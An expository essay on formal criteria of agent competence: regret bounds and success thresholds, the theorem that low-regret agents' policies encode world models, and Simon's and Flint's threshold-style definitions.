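# Regret bounds and success thresholds as criteria of agent competence

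## The question and the two ways of defining competence

An agent, in the sense common to decision theory and reinforcement learning, is something that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Theorists have two main ways of defining when it does so competently. A regret bound limits how far the agent may fall short of some other way of acting, usually the best one possible. A success threshold requires the agent to reach its goals with at least a fixed probability, say 0.9. Given the same two agents, one can be competent only by the first definition and the other only by the second. The choice of definition matters especially to anyone who wants to infer from an agent's competent behaviour that it must hold a model of its environment, or must plan.

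### From behaviour to structure

Behaviour is what a system outputs in response to its inputs, and structure is how it produces those outputs. A forum post, *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, compares two sorting programs. Quicksort picks one element, splits the list into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part the same way. Insertion sort goes through the list and moves each item back to its place. Both turn the same shuffled list into the same sorted list, so nobody who sees only the lists can tell which program ran. Running time could help distinguish them on long lists, so how much behaviour reveals depends partly on what one counts as behaviour. A commenter on the post added that behaviour implies structure only if one already assumes something about what the inside could be like. A box with a button and a live wire may contain a plain switch, or it may contain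 a radio link to a distant circuit that closes the switch.

People still try to infer an agent's internals from its behaviour, often because behaviour is all they have. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that a method that uses only behaviour still works when the agent's owner keeps its internals private. Machine-learning systems are also notoriously hard to predict outside the conditions of their training, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, suggest that people might know better when to rely on a system if they could deduce the accuracy of its world model from its performance.

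The general conjecture is that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, in the earliest post listed on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page. John Wentworth published his own version in September 2022 and offered a bounty for progress. The idea became popular then, according to *Agent structure problem* by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents. These researchers mean something fairly specific by structure, which Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, lists as a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. It is a conjecture only in a loose sense because, as Altair admits, most of its terms still lack the definitions that would make it true or false.

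Dovetail would welcome either answer. If the conjecture holds, an observer could put a lower limit on how agentic a system is without examining its internals. If it fails, systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents internally, and Dovetail considers such systems less dangerous.

The informal argument for the conjecture is about reliability. Actions that help in one environment can do serious harm in another. Dovetail's page *Agent* therefore argues that a system that succeeds in a wide variety of environments must use its observations to work out which one it is in, and that it needs a model of some kind to do so. The argument depends on what counts as success. In Altair's example, the rule "keep to the left wall" always finds the exit in a set of mazes without loops, but nobody would call that rule a model. Turning the argument into a theorem requires specifying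 how much success is enough, on which goals, and compared with what.

### Environments, policies and goals

Much of the recent work uses the same setting. An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, each giving the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities do not change over time.

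Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example with five positions in a row. The agent can try to move left, which succeeds with probability $p_L$, or right, which succeeds with probability $p_R$. If an attempt fails, the agent stays where it is. Stepping outward from either end returns the agent to the centre.

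A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far and the goal it was given to an action, or to a probability for each action if the agent randomises. It fully describes the agent's behaviour but not its internal structure, because very different programs can implement the same policy, just as quicksort and insertion sort implement the same function.

A goal is a condition on the course of events. Richens and colleagues build goals from sub-goals, each a set of states and actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may require several sub-goals in order, and their number is the goal's depth. A goal may also allow alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot can satisfy its instructions either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

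Let $V$ be the probability that an agent achieves a given goal in a given environment, and $V^*$ the highest probability that any policy could reach. Suppose an agent starts in the centre of Cifuentes's row of positions and must reach either end, then be back in the centre on the next step. An agent that always heads for the left end will eventually reach it and then has one try at the step back to the centre, which succeeds with probability $p_L$, so $V = p_L$. For an agent that always heads for the right end, $V = p_R$. No policy can do better than the better of these two, so $V^*$ is the larger of $p_L$ and $p_R$. If $p_L = 0.60$ and $p_R = 0.75$, the left-going agent succeeds with probability 0.60, where 0.75 was attainable.

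### The definitions

The comparator is the policy an agent is measured against. For $V^*$, it is the best of all policies for the given goal. It could instead be the best policy in a smaller comparator class, such as the policies that a machine with little memory can run. An agent that falls far short of the best possible policy may still compare very well with the best policy in such a class.

Additive regret is the plain difference, and a bound on it has the form

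$$V^* - V \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-going agent has an additive regret of 0.15. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on additive regret that must hold for every goal and every variant of the environment the agent might find itself in. In that paper, $V$ is a discounted sum of utilities rather than a probability. Such a sum can be negative or zero, so a difference makes sense where a ratio might not.

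Normalised regret is the shortfall as a fraction of what was attainable:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*}, \qquad \text{so that a bound of } \delta \text{ means} \qquad V \ge (1-\delta)\,V^*.$$

For the left-going agent it is 0.2. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, states the formula for $V^*$ above zero, which excludes only goals that no policy can satisfy. Richens and colleagues use the same measure and prove their theorem about world models for agents within such a bound. They require the bound to hold for every goal up to some depth, whereas Nayebi requires it only on average over a set of goals, a weaker condition that lets an agent fail badly on some of them.

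The word "regret" can mislead readers who know it from online learning, where a learner makes decisions one after another. There it usually refers to a difference, while a guarantee in the form of a ratio is called a competitive ratio. The two also tend to use different comparators. In *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022), the competitive ratio is relative to the unrestricted optimum, and regret is relative to the best fixed policy in a class. Normalised regret is closer to the competitive ratio in both form and comparator. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proves that, in the online problems it considers, no algorithm can keep the ratio constant while its regret grows more slowly than time. This conflict does not arise for success probabilities. Because $V^*$ is at most 1, an agent with normalised regret $\delta$ has additive regret of at most $\delta V^*$, which is at most $\delta$.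 However, additive regret of at most $\delta$ does not guarantee normalised regret of at most $\delta$, and the two can differ most when $V^*$ is small.

A success threshold comes in two versions. The unconditional threshold requires

$$V \ge \theta \quad \text{for every goal in the set.}$$

It involves no comparator at all. The attainable-goal threshold requires

$$V \ge \theta \quad \text{for every goal with } V^* \ge \theta,$$

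and so excuses the agent from goals that no policy could reach with probability $\theta$. Here $V^*$ decides which goals count, but once a goal counts, it no longer matters how much better than $\theta$ the best policy would do.

### Three goals and two agents

In a hypothetical example, agents X and Y both attempt three goals. The best policy achieves the easy goal 95% of the time, the medium one 60% of the time, and the hard one 5% of the time.

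| Goal | $V^*$ | X: $V$ | X: $V^*-V$ | X: $\delta$ | Y: $V$ | Y: $V^*-V$ | Y: $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Long shot | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Under an attainable-goal threshold of 0.9, only the easy goal counts, so X passes with 0.90 and Y fails with 0.76. Under a normalised regret bound of 0.2 on all three goals, Y passes and X fails. Y achieves exactly four fifths of what is possible on each goal, while X achieves only half of what is possible on the middling goal and almost none of what is possible on the long shot. An unconditional threshold of 0.9 is useless here because no policy achieves the middling goal more than 60% of the time, so no agent can pass.

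Lowering the attainable-goal threshold can make a passing agent fail. With the same numbers, both agents pass at $\theta = 0.7$, where the easy goal is still the only one that counts. At 0.5 both fail, because the middling goal now counts too and they reach it with probabilities of only 0.30 and 0.48. At 0.3 both pass again. Relaxing a regret bound never makes a passing agent fail, since an agent that meets a bound of 0.2 also meets one of 0.3.

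On the long shot, an additive regret bound of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires only $V \ge 0.05 - 0.05 = 0$, which every agent satisfies. An agent with success probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0 therefore meets the bound on all three goals, although it never achieves the long shot and may not attempt it. A normalised bound of $\delta = 0.2$ requires at least 0.04 on that goal. The additive bound is stricter on the easy goal, where it requires 0.90 and the normalised bound requires only 0.76. The two bounds are equal at $V^* = \varepsilon/\delta$, here 0.25, and the normalised bound is stricter below that value.

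A user may hardly care whether the agent achieves a very difficult goal 4% of the time or never. The difference matters more to someone trying to learn about the environment from the agent's choices. An agent that is allowed to ignore a goal can choose arbitrarily when it faces that goal, and arbitrary choices provide no evidence about the environment.

### Three things one might conclude

"The agent must know something about its world" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

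The weakest is that the policy carries information about the environment. Suppose an observer knows that an agent on Cifuentes's row has a normalised regret of at most 0.2 for the goal described earlier, and sees that it always heads left. Then $p_L$ must be at least 0.8 times $p_R$. This rules out every environment in which going right is much better, but the observer still cannot tell whether $p_L$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Harwood and colleagues measure this kind of information for a policy that is exactly optimal. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ deterministic policies without memory, and if all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is the best one in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is optimal therefore yields $n \log m$ bits. With five states and two actions, that is five bits, whereas specifying such an environment fully takes forty independent probabilities.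 *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the word "model" in a similarly weak sense. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world, and it need not contain a working copy of the world's dynamics.

Recovering a world model is much more demanding. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. For the row of positions, that would mean estimates of $p_L$ and $p_R$, whereas the information above was only a comparison between them. Such a model can be recovered from a policy if there is a procedure that takes the policy, and the knowledge that the policy is competent, and returns the estimates. Nayebi separates this from the claim that an agent must keep certain distinctions in its memory. That claim can hold even when the agent sees too little of the environment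 for anyone to infer the transition probabilities from its behaviour.

The strongest conclusion is that the agent plans, meaning that some process inside it generates candidate courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and selects among them. The left-going agent might have done this, or it might equally be a table in which somebody wrote "left" next to that goal. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. No choice of $\delta$ or $\theta$ can by itself distinguish a planner from a table that implements the same policy, because the two have the same $V$ on every goal and so meet or fail the same criteria.

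## Competence as low regret against the best possible policy

Researchers in robotics and machine learning have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from agents that just react to what they sense. Many recent systems seem to support his view, since their designers train them to act without giving them an explicit model. Richens and colleagues asked whether this "model-free" approach could produce agents that handle a wide range of goals, and concluded that any such agent must have a model. If an agent has low enough regret on a rich enough set of goals, an observer can compute an accurate model of the environment from its policy, however the agent was built.

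Richens and colleagues reach this conclusion from an assumption about competence alone. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's from the 1950s, start from axioms of rational preference and show that an agent who obeys them acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. They object that current AI systems break the axioms, and that the beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. One could fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that picks its actions at random. They object similarly to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. The "model" in that theorem is just the controller's policy, which may prescribe the same action in every state. They consider competence a better starting point because one can measure it.

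### The definition and the theorem

Their definition applies the normalised regret bound, $V \ge (1-\delta)\,V^*$, to every goal up to a maximum depth $D$. The best possible policy, whose value is $V^*$, has no limit on memory or computing power. They call $\delta$ the agent's failure rate, which is slightly misleading because an agent with $\delta = 0$ can still fail most of the time if the goals are hard. If the maintenance robot faces a machine that is nearly beyond repair, in a building where engineers are hard to find, even the best possible policy would usually fail, and the definition compares the robot only with that policy. The definition also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and does not randomise.

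The main theorem, Theorem 1 in the paper, states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P = P(s' \mid s, a)$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(D-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error bound shrinks as the goal depth $D$ increases and grows as the regret $\delta$ increases. For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the bound goes to zero as $D$ increases.

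### The either-or goal

The proof is a recipe for questioning the agent. Take Cifuentes's row of five positions, and suppose an observer wants to know the probability $p$ that a move to the right from the centre succeeds. The observer can set goals and watch what the agent does, but has no other access to the environment. So the observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways:

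- open with the action "left", and then succeed on at most $k$ of the next $n$ attempts to move right from the centre;
- open with the action "right", and then succeed on more than $k$ of the next $n$ attempts.

The opening action is only a declaration and does not count as an attempt. Any two different actions would serve. After either declaration, the agent must get to the centre, try to move right, and return to the centre to try again, until it has made $n$ attempts. It cannot influence how any attempt turns out, so its opening action is a bet on whether the number of successes will exceed $k$.

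In the formal language of goals, each possible order of successes and failures is a separate sequence of sub-goals, and the either-or goal joins many such sequences with "or". Each sequence starts with one sub-goal for the opening action. Every attempt then adds two more, one for being in the centre and moving right and one for the outcome, so $n$ attempts make a goal of depth $2n+1$.

The best attainable probability on each side comes from the binomial distribution. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $n$ independent attempts, so that

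$$P(X = r) = \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r}.$$

The highest attainable probability of success is $P(X \le k)$ for a policy that declares "at most $k$" and $P(X > k)$ for one that declares "more than $k$". The agent can always return to the centre eventually, because every state is reachable from every other and the goal sets no deadline. To show that the agent cannot exceed these binomial probabilities, Richens and colleagues imagine giving it an extra action that returns it to the centre instantly. An extra action cannot lower the best attainable probability, yet even with it the agent can do no better than make $n$ independent attempts.

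### The point at which the agent switches

Write $F(k)$ for $P(X \le k)$, and suppose the agent declares "at most $k$". Its probability of success is then at most $F(k)$, even if it does everything right afterwards. The regret bound requires that probability to be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best available, and hence at least $(1-\delta)$ times what the other declaration offered. So

$$F(k) \ge (1-\delta)\,\bigl(1 - F(k)\bigr), \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad F(k) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

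If the agent declares "more than $k$" instead, the same argument gives $1 - F(k) \ge (1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. This lower bound is 1/2 for an optimal agent and about 0.44 for one with $\delta = 0.2$. An agent can therefore choose the less likely side only when the two probabilities are fairly close.

The observer now sets the goal again and again, raising $k$ from 0 to $n$. At $k = n$ the agent has to declare "at most", since it cannot succeed more than $n$ times in $n$ attempts. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ at which it makes that declaration. One step earlier it was still declaring "more than", and having more than $k^*-1$ successes is the same as having at least $k^*$. Both inequalities therefore apply at the switch:

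$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

So $k^*$ cannot be far out in either tail of the distribution. For an optimal agent, $k^*$ is a median of $X$. Since the mean of $X$ is $np$, the observer estimates $p$ as $k^*/n$.

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality turns this into an error bound. It limits the probability that any random variable exceeds its mean by $t$ standard deviations or more to $1/(1+t^2)$. Suppose that $k^*$ lies $t$ standard deviations above $np$. Then

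$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \le P(X \ge k^*) \le \frac{1}{1+t^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t^2 \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

The same reasoning covers a $k^*$ below the mean. The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, so dividing by $n$ gives

$$\left|\frac{k^*}{n} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

Substituting $n = (D-1)/2$ gives the bound in the theorem.

This also explains why even a poor agent's choices reveal a lot about $p$ when its goals are deep. With many attempts, the proportion of successes is almost sure to be close to $p$. For most values of $k$, one declaration is therefore nearly certain to succeed and the other is nearly certain to fail, and an agent that chooses the wrong one has a regret close to 1. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ can give the same bound as one with $\delta = 0.2$, but it needs eight times as many attempts.

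Rare transitions are harder to recover. If $p = 0.01$, the chance of no success in 50 attempts is 0.61, so even an optimal agent declares "at most 0" and the observer's estimate is zero, just as it would be if the transition were impossible. An optimal agent bets on at least one success only when there are 69 or more attempts. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or imperfect performance need only have learned the more common transitions.

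### A worked example

Suppose $p = 0.3$ and $n = 50$, so the goal depth is 101 and the mean number of successes is 15. The last column below gives the regret of an agent that makes the less promising declaration and then carries it out perfectly.

| $k$ | $P(X \le k)$ | $P(X > k)$ | Regret of the worse declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.223 | 0.777 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.19 |
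| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.54 |

An optimal agent switches at $k = 15$, and the estimate is 0.30. An observer who sees this switch and knows the agent is optimal can conclude that $p$ lies between about 0.291 and 0.311, because 15 is a median of the distribution only for values of $p$ in that range.

An agent with $\delta = 0.2$ may make the wrong declaration only at $k = 14$, where the regret is 0.19. It therefore switches at 14 or 15, and the estimate is 0.28 or 0.30. If it switches at 15, the observer can place $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.32.

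The theorem guarantees much less than this. Its bound is 0.065 for the optimal agent and 0.072 for the other agent, whereas the real uncertainty is about ±0.01 and ±0.02. Most of the gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution and so makes no use of the binomial's shape. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, Richens and colleagues use a normal approximation instead and find that the error is of order $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. The term that depends on regret is $\delta\sqrt{\pi p(1-p)/8n}$, which is 0.008 here. For an optimal agent that term is zero, and the error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

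The theorem assumes low regret on every goal up to depth $D$, but the proof uses only the either-or goals, about $n$ of them for each transition. These goals are still elaborate, since 50 attempts can have about $10^{15}$ different sequences of outcomes and each goal has to list them all. Cifuentes reports a version in which each goal joins only two sequences, with an error that falls as $\log n / n$.

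### Why one-step goals are not enough

At depth 1 the error bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that this reflects a fact about agents with very short horizons, not a weakness of the proof. The theorem concerns "myopic" goals, which the agent must meet in the state immediately after its first action. Even when an agent is optimal for every myopic goal, its policy cannot be used to bound any individual transition probability.

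For any myopic goal, the agent picks the action most likely to lead to one of the desired states. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. All actions there are equally good for every myopic goal, so the agent's choices for every starting state and every set of desired states are optimal there too, whatever they are. Any single transition in such an environment could have any probability from 0 to 1, so the agent's choices don't rule out any value for that probability.

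Such an agent's choices still show how probabilities compare. If it chooses "right" over "left" to reach some state, that state must be at least as likely after "right" as after "left". This is information in the weakest of the three senses distinguished earlier, and it doesn't determine how large either probability is.

The smallest either-or goal, with one attempt and $k = 0$, already does better. It has depth 3, and the agent must bet on whether a single move to the right will fail or succeed. An optimal agent's bet shows whether $p$ is below or above one half. The bet compares the chances of opposite outcomes after the same action, whereas the myopic goal compares two actions by their chances of producing the same outcome. The comparison between opposite outcomes is visible only if the agent declares its bet before acting, so the goal must extend beyond the next step.

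### The experiment

Richens and colleagues also tried to recover models from simulated agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a record of between 500 and 10,000 steps taken at random, then planned with its estimates. The researchers trained ten agents on different records of each length and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

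A simpler kind of either-or goal than the one in the proof can also be used to estimate the success probability $p$, with a weaker guarantee. The goal is either $n$ failures in a row or $m$ successes in a row, so the agent has to compare $(1-p)^n$ with $p^m$. The observer raises $m$ until the agent changes its choice, then solves for $p$. If $p = 0.3$ and $n = 50$, a well-informed agent chooses the successes up to $m = 14$ and the failures from $m = 15$ on, so the observer estimates $p$ at about 0.30. Near the switch, either run has a chance of only a few in a hundred million. Normalised regret can still distinguish a good choice from a bad one at such small probabilities, whereas any realistic success threshold would require nothing of the agent on this goal.

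None of the agents met the definition of competence, because at every length of training and every goal depth, their regret was 1 on some goals. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. For goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 after 500 steps of experience and 0.034 after 10,000. The researchers also worked out the greatest depth at which each agent kept its mean regret to 0.04. As that depth $n$ increased, the mean error fell in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in the theorem's bound.

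That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because more training improves both the depth an agent can handle and the accuracy of its estimates. For a fixed agent, deeper goals soon stop reducing the error. After 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably comes from the agent's own estimates. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives a standard error of 0.04. At depth 200, the error also roughly halved each time the experience quadrupled, as sampling error does, falling from 0.155 at 500 steps to 0.073 at 2,000 and 0.036 at 8,000.

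The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that the agent was built to have, even when the agent violates the theorem's assumptions. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one, so that claim depends on the theorem.

### Agents that randomise and agents judged on average

Many common training methods produce agents that randomise their actions. Such an agent might open with "left" 70% of the time and "right" otherwise, so one opening action no longer shows which side it favours. Nayebi extends the theory to these agents and replaces the bound on regret for every goal with a bound on average regret.

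His starting point, Lemma 1, concerns a single choice between two options. Let $u_1$ be the success probability of the better option and $u_2$ that of the worse one, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. The agent then succeeds with probability $V = u_1 - w(u_1 - u_2)$, while $V^* = u_1$. It follows that

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{u_1 - u_2}{u_1}.$$

The regret equals the probability of the wrong choice times the relative gap between the options. An agent with low regret must therefore choose well most of the time if the gap is wide, but it can often choose wrongly and still have low regret if the gap is narrow.

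The last column of the table above shows this relative gap. With a regret bound of 0.2, a randomising agent may make the wrong declaration up to 39% of the time at $k = 13$, and any fraction of the time at $k = 14$. Even at $k = 10$, where "more than 10" has a probability of 0.92, it may make the wrong declaration 22% of the time, whereas a deterministic agent with the same bound could never do so.

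To recover $p$ from such an agent, Nayebi takes the probability that it declares "more than $k$", adds up these probabilities over all $k$ from 0 to $n$, subtracts one half and divides by $n$. An optimal agent always declares "more than" when $k$ is below the median and "at most" from the median onwards, so in its case the sum is the median itself. His Theorem 1 then bounds the average error over all transitions. If $\bar\delta$ is the regret averaged over all transitions and all values of $k$, then for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2,

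$$\text{average error} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} + \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

A bet is clear if its better side has probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$, and close otherwise. We learn almost nothing from close bets, but only about $\sqrt n$ of the $n+1$ values of $k$ give close bets. The first term comes from these close bets, and the second comes from the clear bets, where Lemma 1 limits how often the agent can be wrong.

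The second term does not shrink as goals get deeper. Its multiplier is always greater than 1, so the bound cannot fall below $\bar\delta$. The bound for deterministic agents, by contrast, goes to zero as depth increases, whatever the regret. Any theorem about average regret will have a limit like this. For example, an agent that is perfect on four fifths of the transitions and fails completely on the rest has an average regret of 0.2, and no goal of any depth will reveal the remaining fifth.

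The theorem is therefore informative only for agents that have very low average regret on very deep goals. With 50 attempts, an average regret of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.25$, the first two terms add up to 0.54, which is too large to be a useful bound on the error of a probability. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, they add up to 0.03.

Cifuentes keeps the requirement that regret be low on every goal and allows only the randomising. His theorem needs $\delta$ to be below 1/2, and a coin-tossing agent shows why. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose its declaration and then carries it out perfectly. It succeeds on every either-or goal with probability

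$$\tfrac12 F(k) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - F(k)\bigr) = \tfrac12.$$

An agent that declares either side with equal probability has regret of at most 1/2 on these goals, because $V^*$ is at most 1, but its declarations carry no information about $p$. If the regret bound $\delta$ is below 1/2, an agent must favour the likelier side more than half the time once that side's probability exceeds $1/2 + \delta/(2(1-\delta))$, which is 0.625 for $\delta = 0.2$. In the worked example, the side it chooses more often must then switch at 14, 15 or 16. The guaranteed error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent with the same regret. Randomising makes the model an observer can recover less precise, but it cannot hide the model if the agent has low regret on every goal.

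### Changing the environment instead of the goal

In all these results, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had earlier kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. Their agent has one utility function and must cope with interventions, which are outside changes to variables in the environment. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects, and must judge the patients' risks correctly without first experimenting on them.

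The regret here is additive, meaning that after each intervention the agent's expected utility may fall short of the best possible by at most $\delta$. Using a plain difference is less of a drawback here than it would be for goals of very different difficulty, because there is only one utility function and so no need to put easy and hard goals on a common scale.

If the agent is optimal under every intervention in a large family, its policies determine a causal model of all the variables that affect its utility. A causal model records which variables influence which, and how strongly, and so lets one predict the effects of further interventions. The result holds for all environments except a finely tuned set of measure zero. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when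 $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. To recover the model from the agent's policies, the observer mixes interventions in varying proportions and looks for the mixture at which the agent changes its decision, a method similar to the either-or goal.

Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose the state consists of two variables, one of which influences the other within a single time step. The transition probabilities can be the same whichever variable influences the other. An agent that knows those probabilities can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing the direction of influence, but it needs the direction to predict what happens when someone intervenes on one of the variables.

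Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, are even harder to answer. Nayebi illustrates this with a hidden coin that determines the next state, which is either 0 or 1. In one environment, the state equals the coin whichever action the agent takes. In another, action 0 leaves the result as it is and action 1 reverses it. Both actions lead to each state half the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if action 0 has just led to state 1, action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first environment and to state 0 in the second. No amount of success on the either-or goals could show which environment the agent is in.

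The causal theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second condition holds for diagnosis and classification but not for moving along a row of positions. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be dropped, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

### The limits its authors acknowledge

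Richens and colleagues prove their theorem only for agents that see the whole state of the environment. The proof does not directly apply to agents that see only part of it, because the two sides of an either-or goal no longer isolate a single transition probability, and different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour.

A regret bound also does not show whether the agent plans with the model that its policy encodes. Under the theorem, low regret implies that an agent has a world model, but high regret is no evidence that it lacks one. An agent may have an excellent model and plan badly with it. Its regret will then be high, and the theorem will not guarantee that its behaviour reveals the model, although researchers might still find it in the agent's internal activations.

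## Competence as reaching goals above a fixed probability

People who use an agent mostly want to know how often it will succeed. They cannot learn this from a regret bound, because an agent with zero regret may still fail most of the time. If a maintenance robot meets a success threshold of 0.9, its owner can plan on it repairing the machine at least nine times in ten.

An unconditional threshold also requires no ideal policy. To calculate regret, someone has to work out $V^*$, which means finding the best of all policies in an environment that nobody may understand well. To estimate $V$, an observer only has to set the goal many times and count the successes. (The attainable-goal threshold loses part of this advantage, because one needs at least a rough idea of $V^*$ to decide which goals count.)

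Thresholds also fit how people recognise purposeful behaviour. When a system ends up in the same small set of outcomes from many different starting points, we suspect that something is steering it, without first asking how much better it could have done.

### Aspiration levels

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, defended a standard of this kind as a description of how people choose. Economists at the time assumed that a decision-maker knows the value and probability of every outcome of every option and picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity. He suggested that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stop when they find one. He called the dividing line the aspiration level,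 a term from psychology.

Stopping a search once it finds a good option, rather than continuing until it finds the best one, can save a lot of work. Simon tested this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but finding a line that led to a clearly won position required examining fewer than 100 of them in each case.

An obvious objection is that some satisfactory outcomes are better than others. Simon imagines someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that the seller may never have to choose between them, since offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may also be a fair approximation if additional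 money matters less and less above some price.

A success threshold needs both Simon's dividing line, which applies to outcomes, and $\theta$, which applies to probabilities. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the goal is to sell for at least $15,000 within three days. The best policy accepts the first offer of $15,000 or more and succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, so no seller can meet a threshold of 0.9 for this goal. Either adding a fourth day or lowering the minimum price to $14,000 would raise the attainable probability to about 0.94.

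Simon expected people to make that second kind of adjustment. In his account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so some option will eventually be good enough. This solves the problem of impossible demands, but the standard is no longer fixed. It moves towards what the environment allows, much as a standard based on $V^*$ would, although the seller never calculates $V^*$.

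Simon also shows, in an appendix, how to set the level optimally. The right acceptance price on any day is the price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offer and continuing optimally. If the seller in the example must take whatever comes on the third day, that offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who reaches the second day can then expect $16,250 on average, which is the right acceptance price for the first day. But this calculation requires knowing the whole distribution of future offers. A seller who lacks that information can start high, watch what comes in and adjust, and Simon thinks this is what people do. His 1956 sequel examined the environments in which such simple methods work.

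### Small targets and broad basins

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines success for physical systems in general, whether or not they make choices. He calls a system optimising if it tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples of an optimising system is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. Most programs fail or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable while they are running, but this one corrects the new guess. Another example is a team of builders with a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.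 Neither is a bottle cap. It keeps the water in the bottle, but a water molecule placed outside shows no tendency to return.

Flint sets no minimum probability, but it is easy to add one to his definition by requiring the system to reach the target with probability at least $\theta$ from every starting point in the basin and under every disturbance in some range. Applying this criterion doesn't require working out what the best possible system would have done.

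The target has to be small, because if it covers 95% of all configurations, a system that wanders at random among them passes a threshold of 0.9. So even an absolute standard involves some comparison with what would have happened anyway. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky based an earlier definition, which Flint discusses, on this comparison. It measures optimisation by how unlikely it is that an equally good result would have arisen spontaneously.

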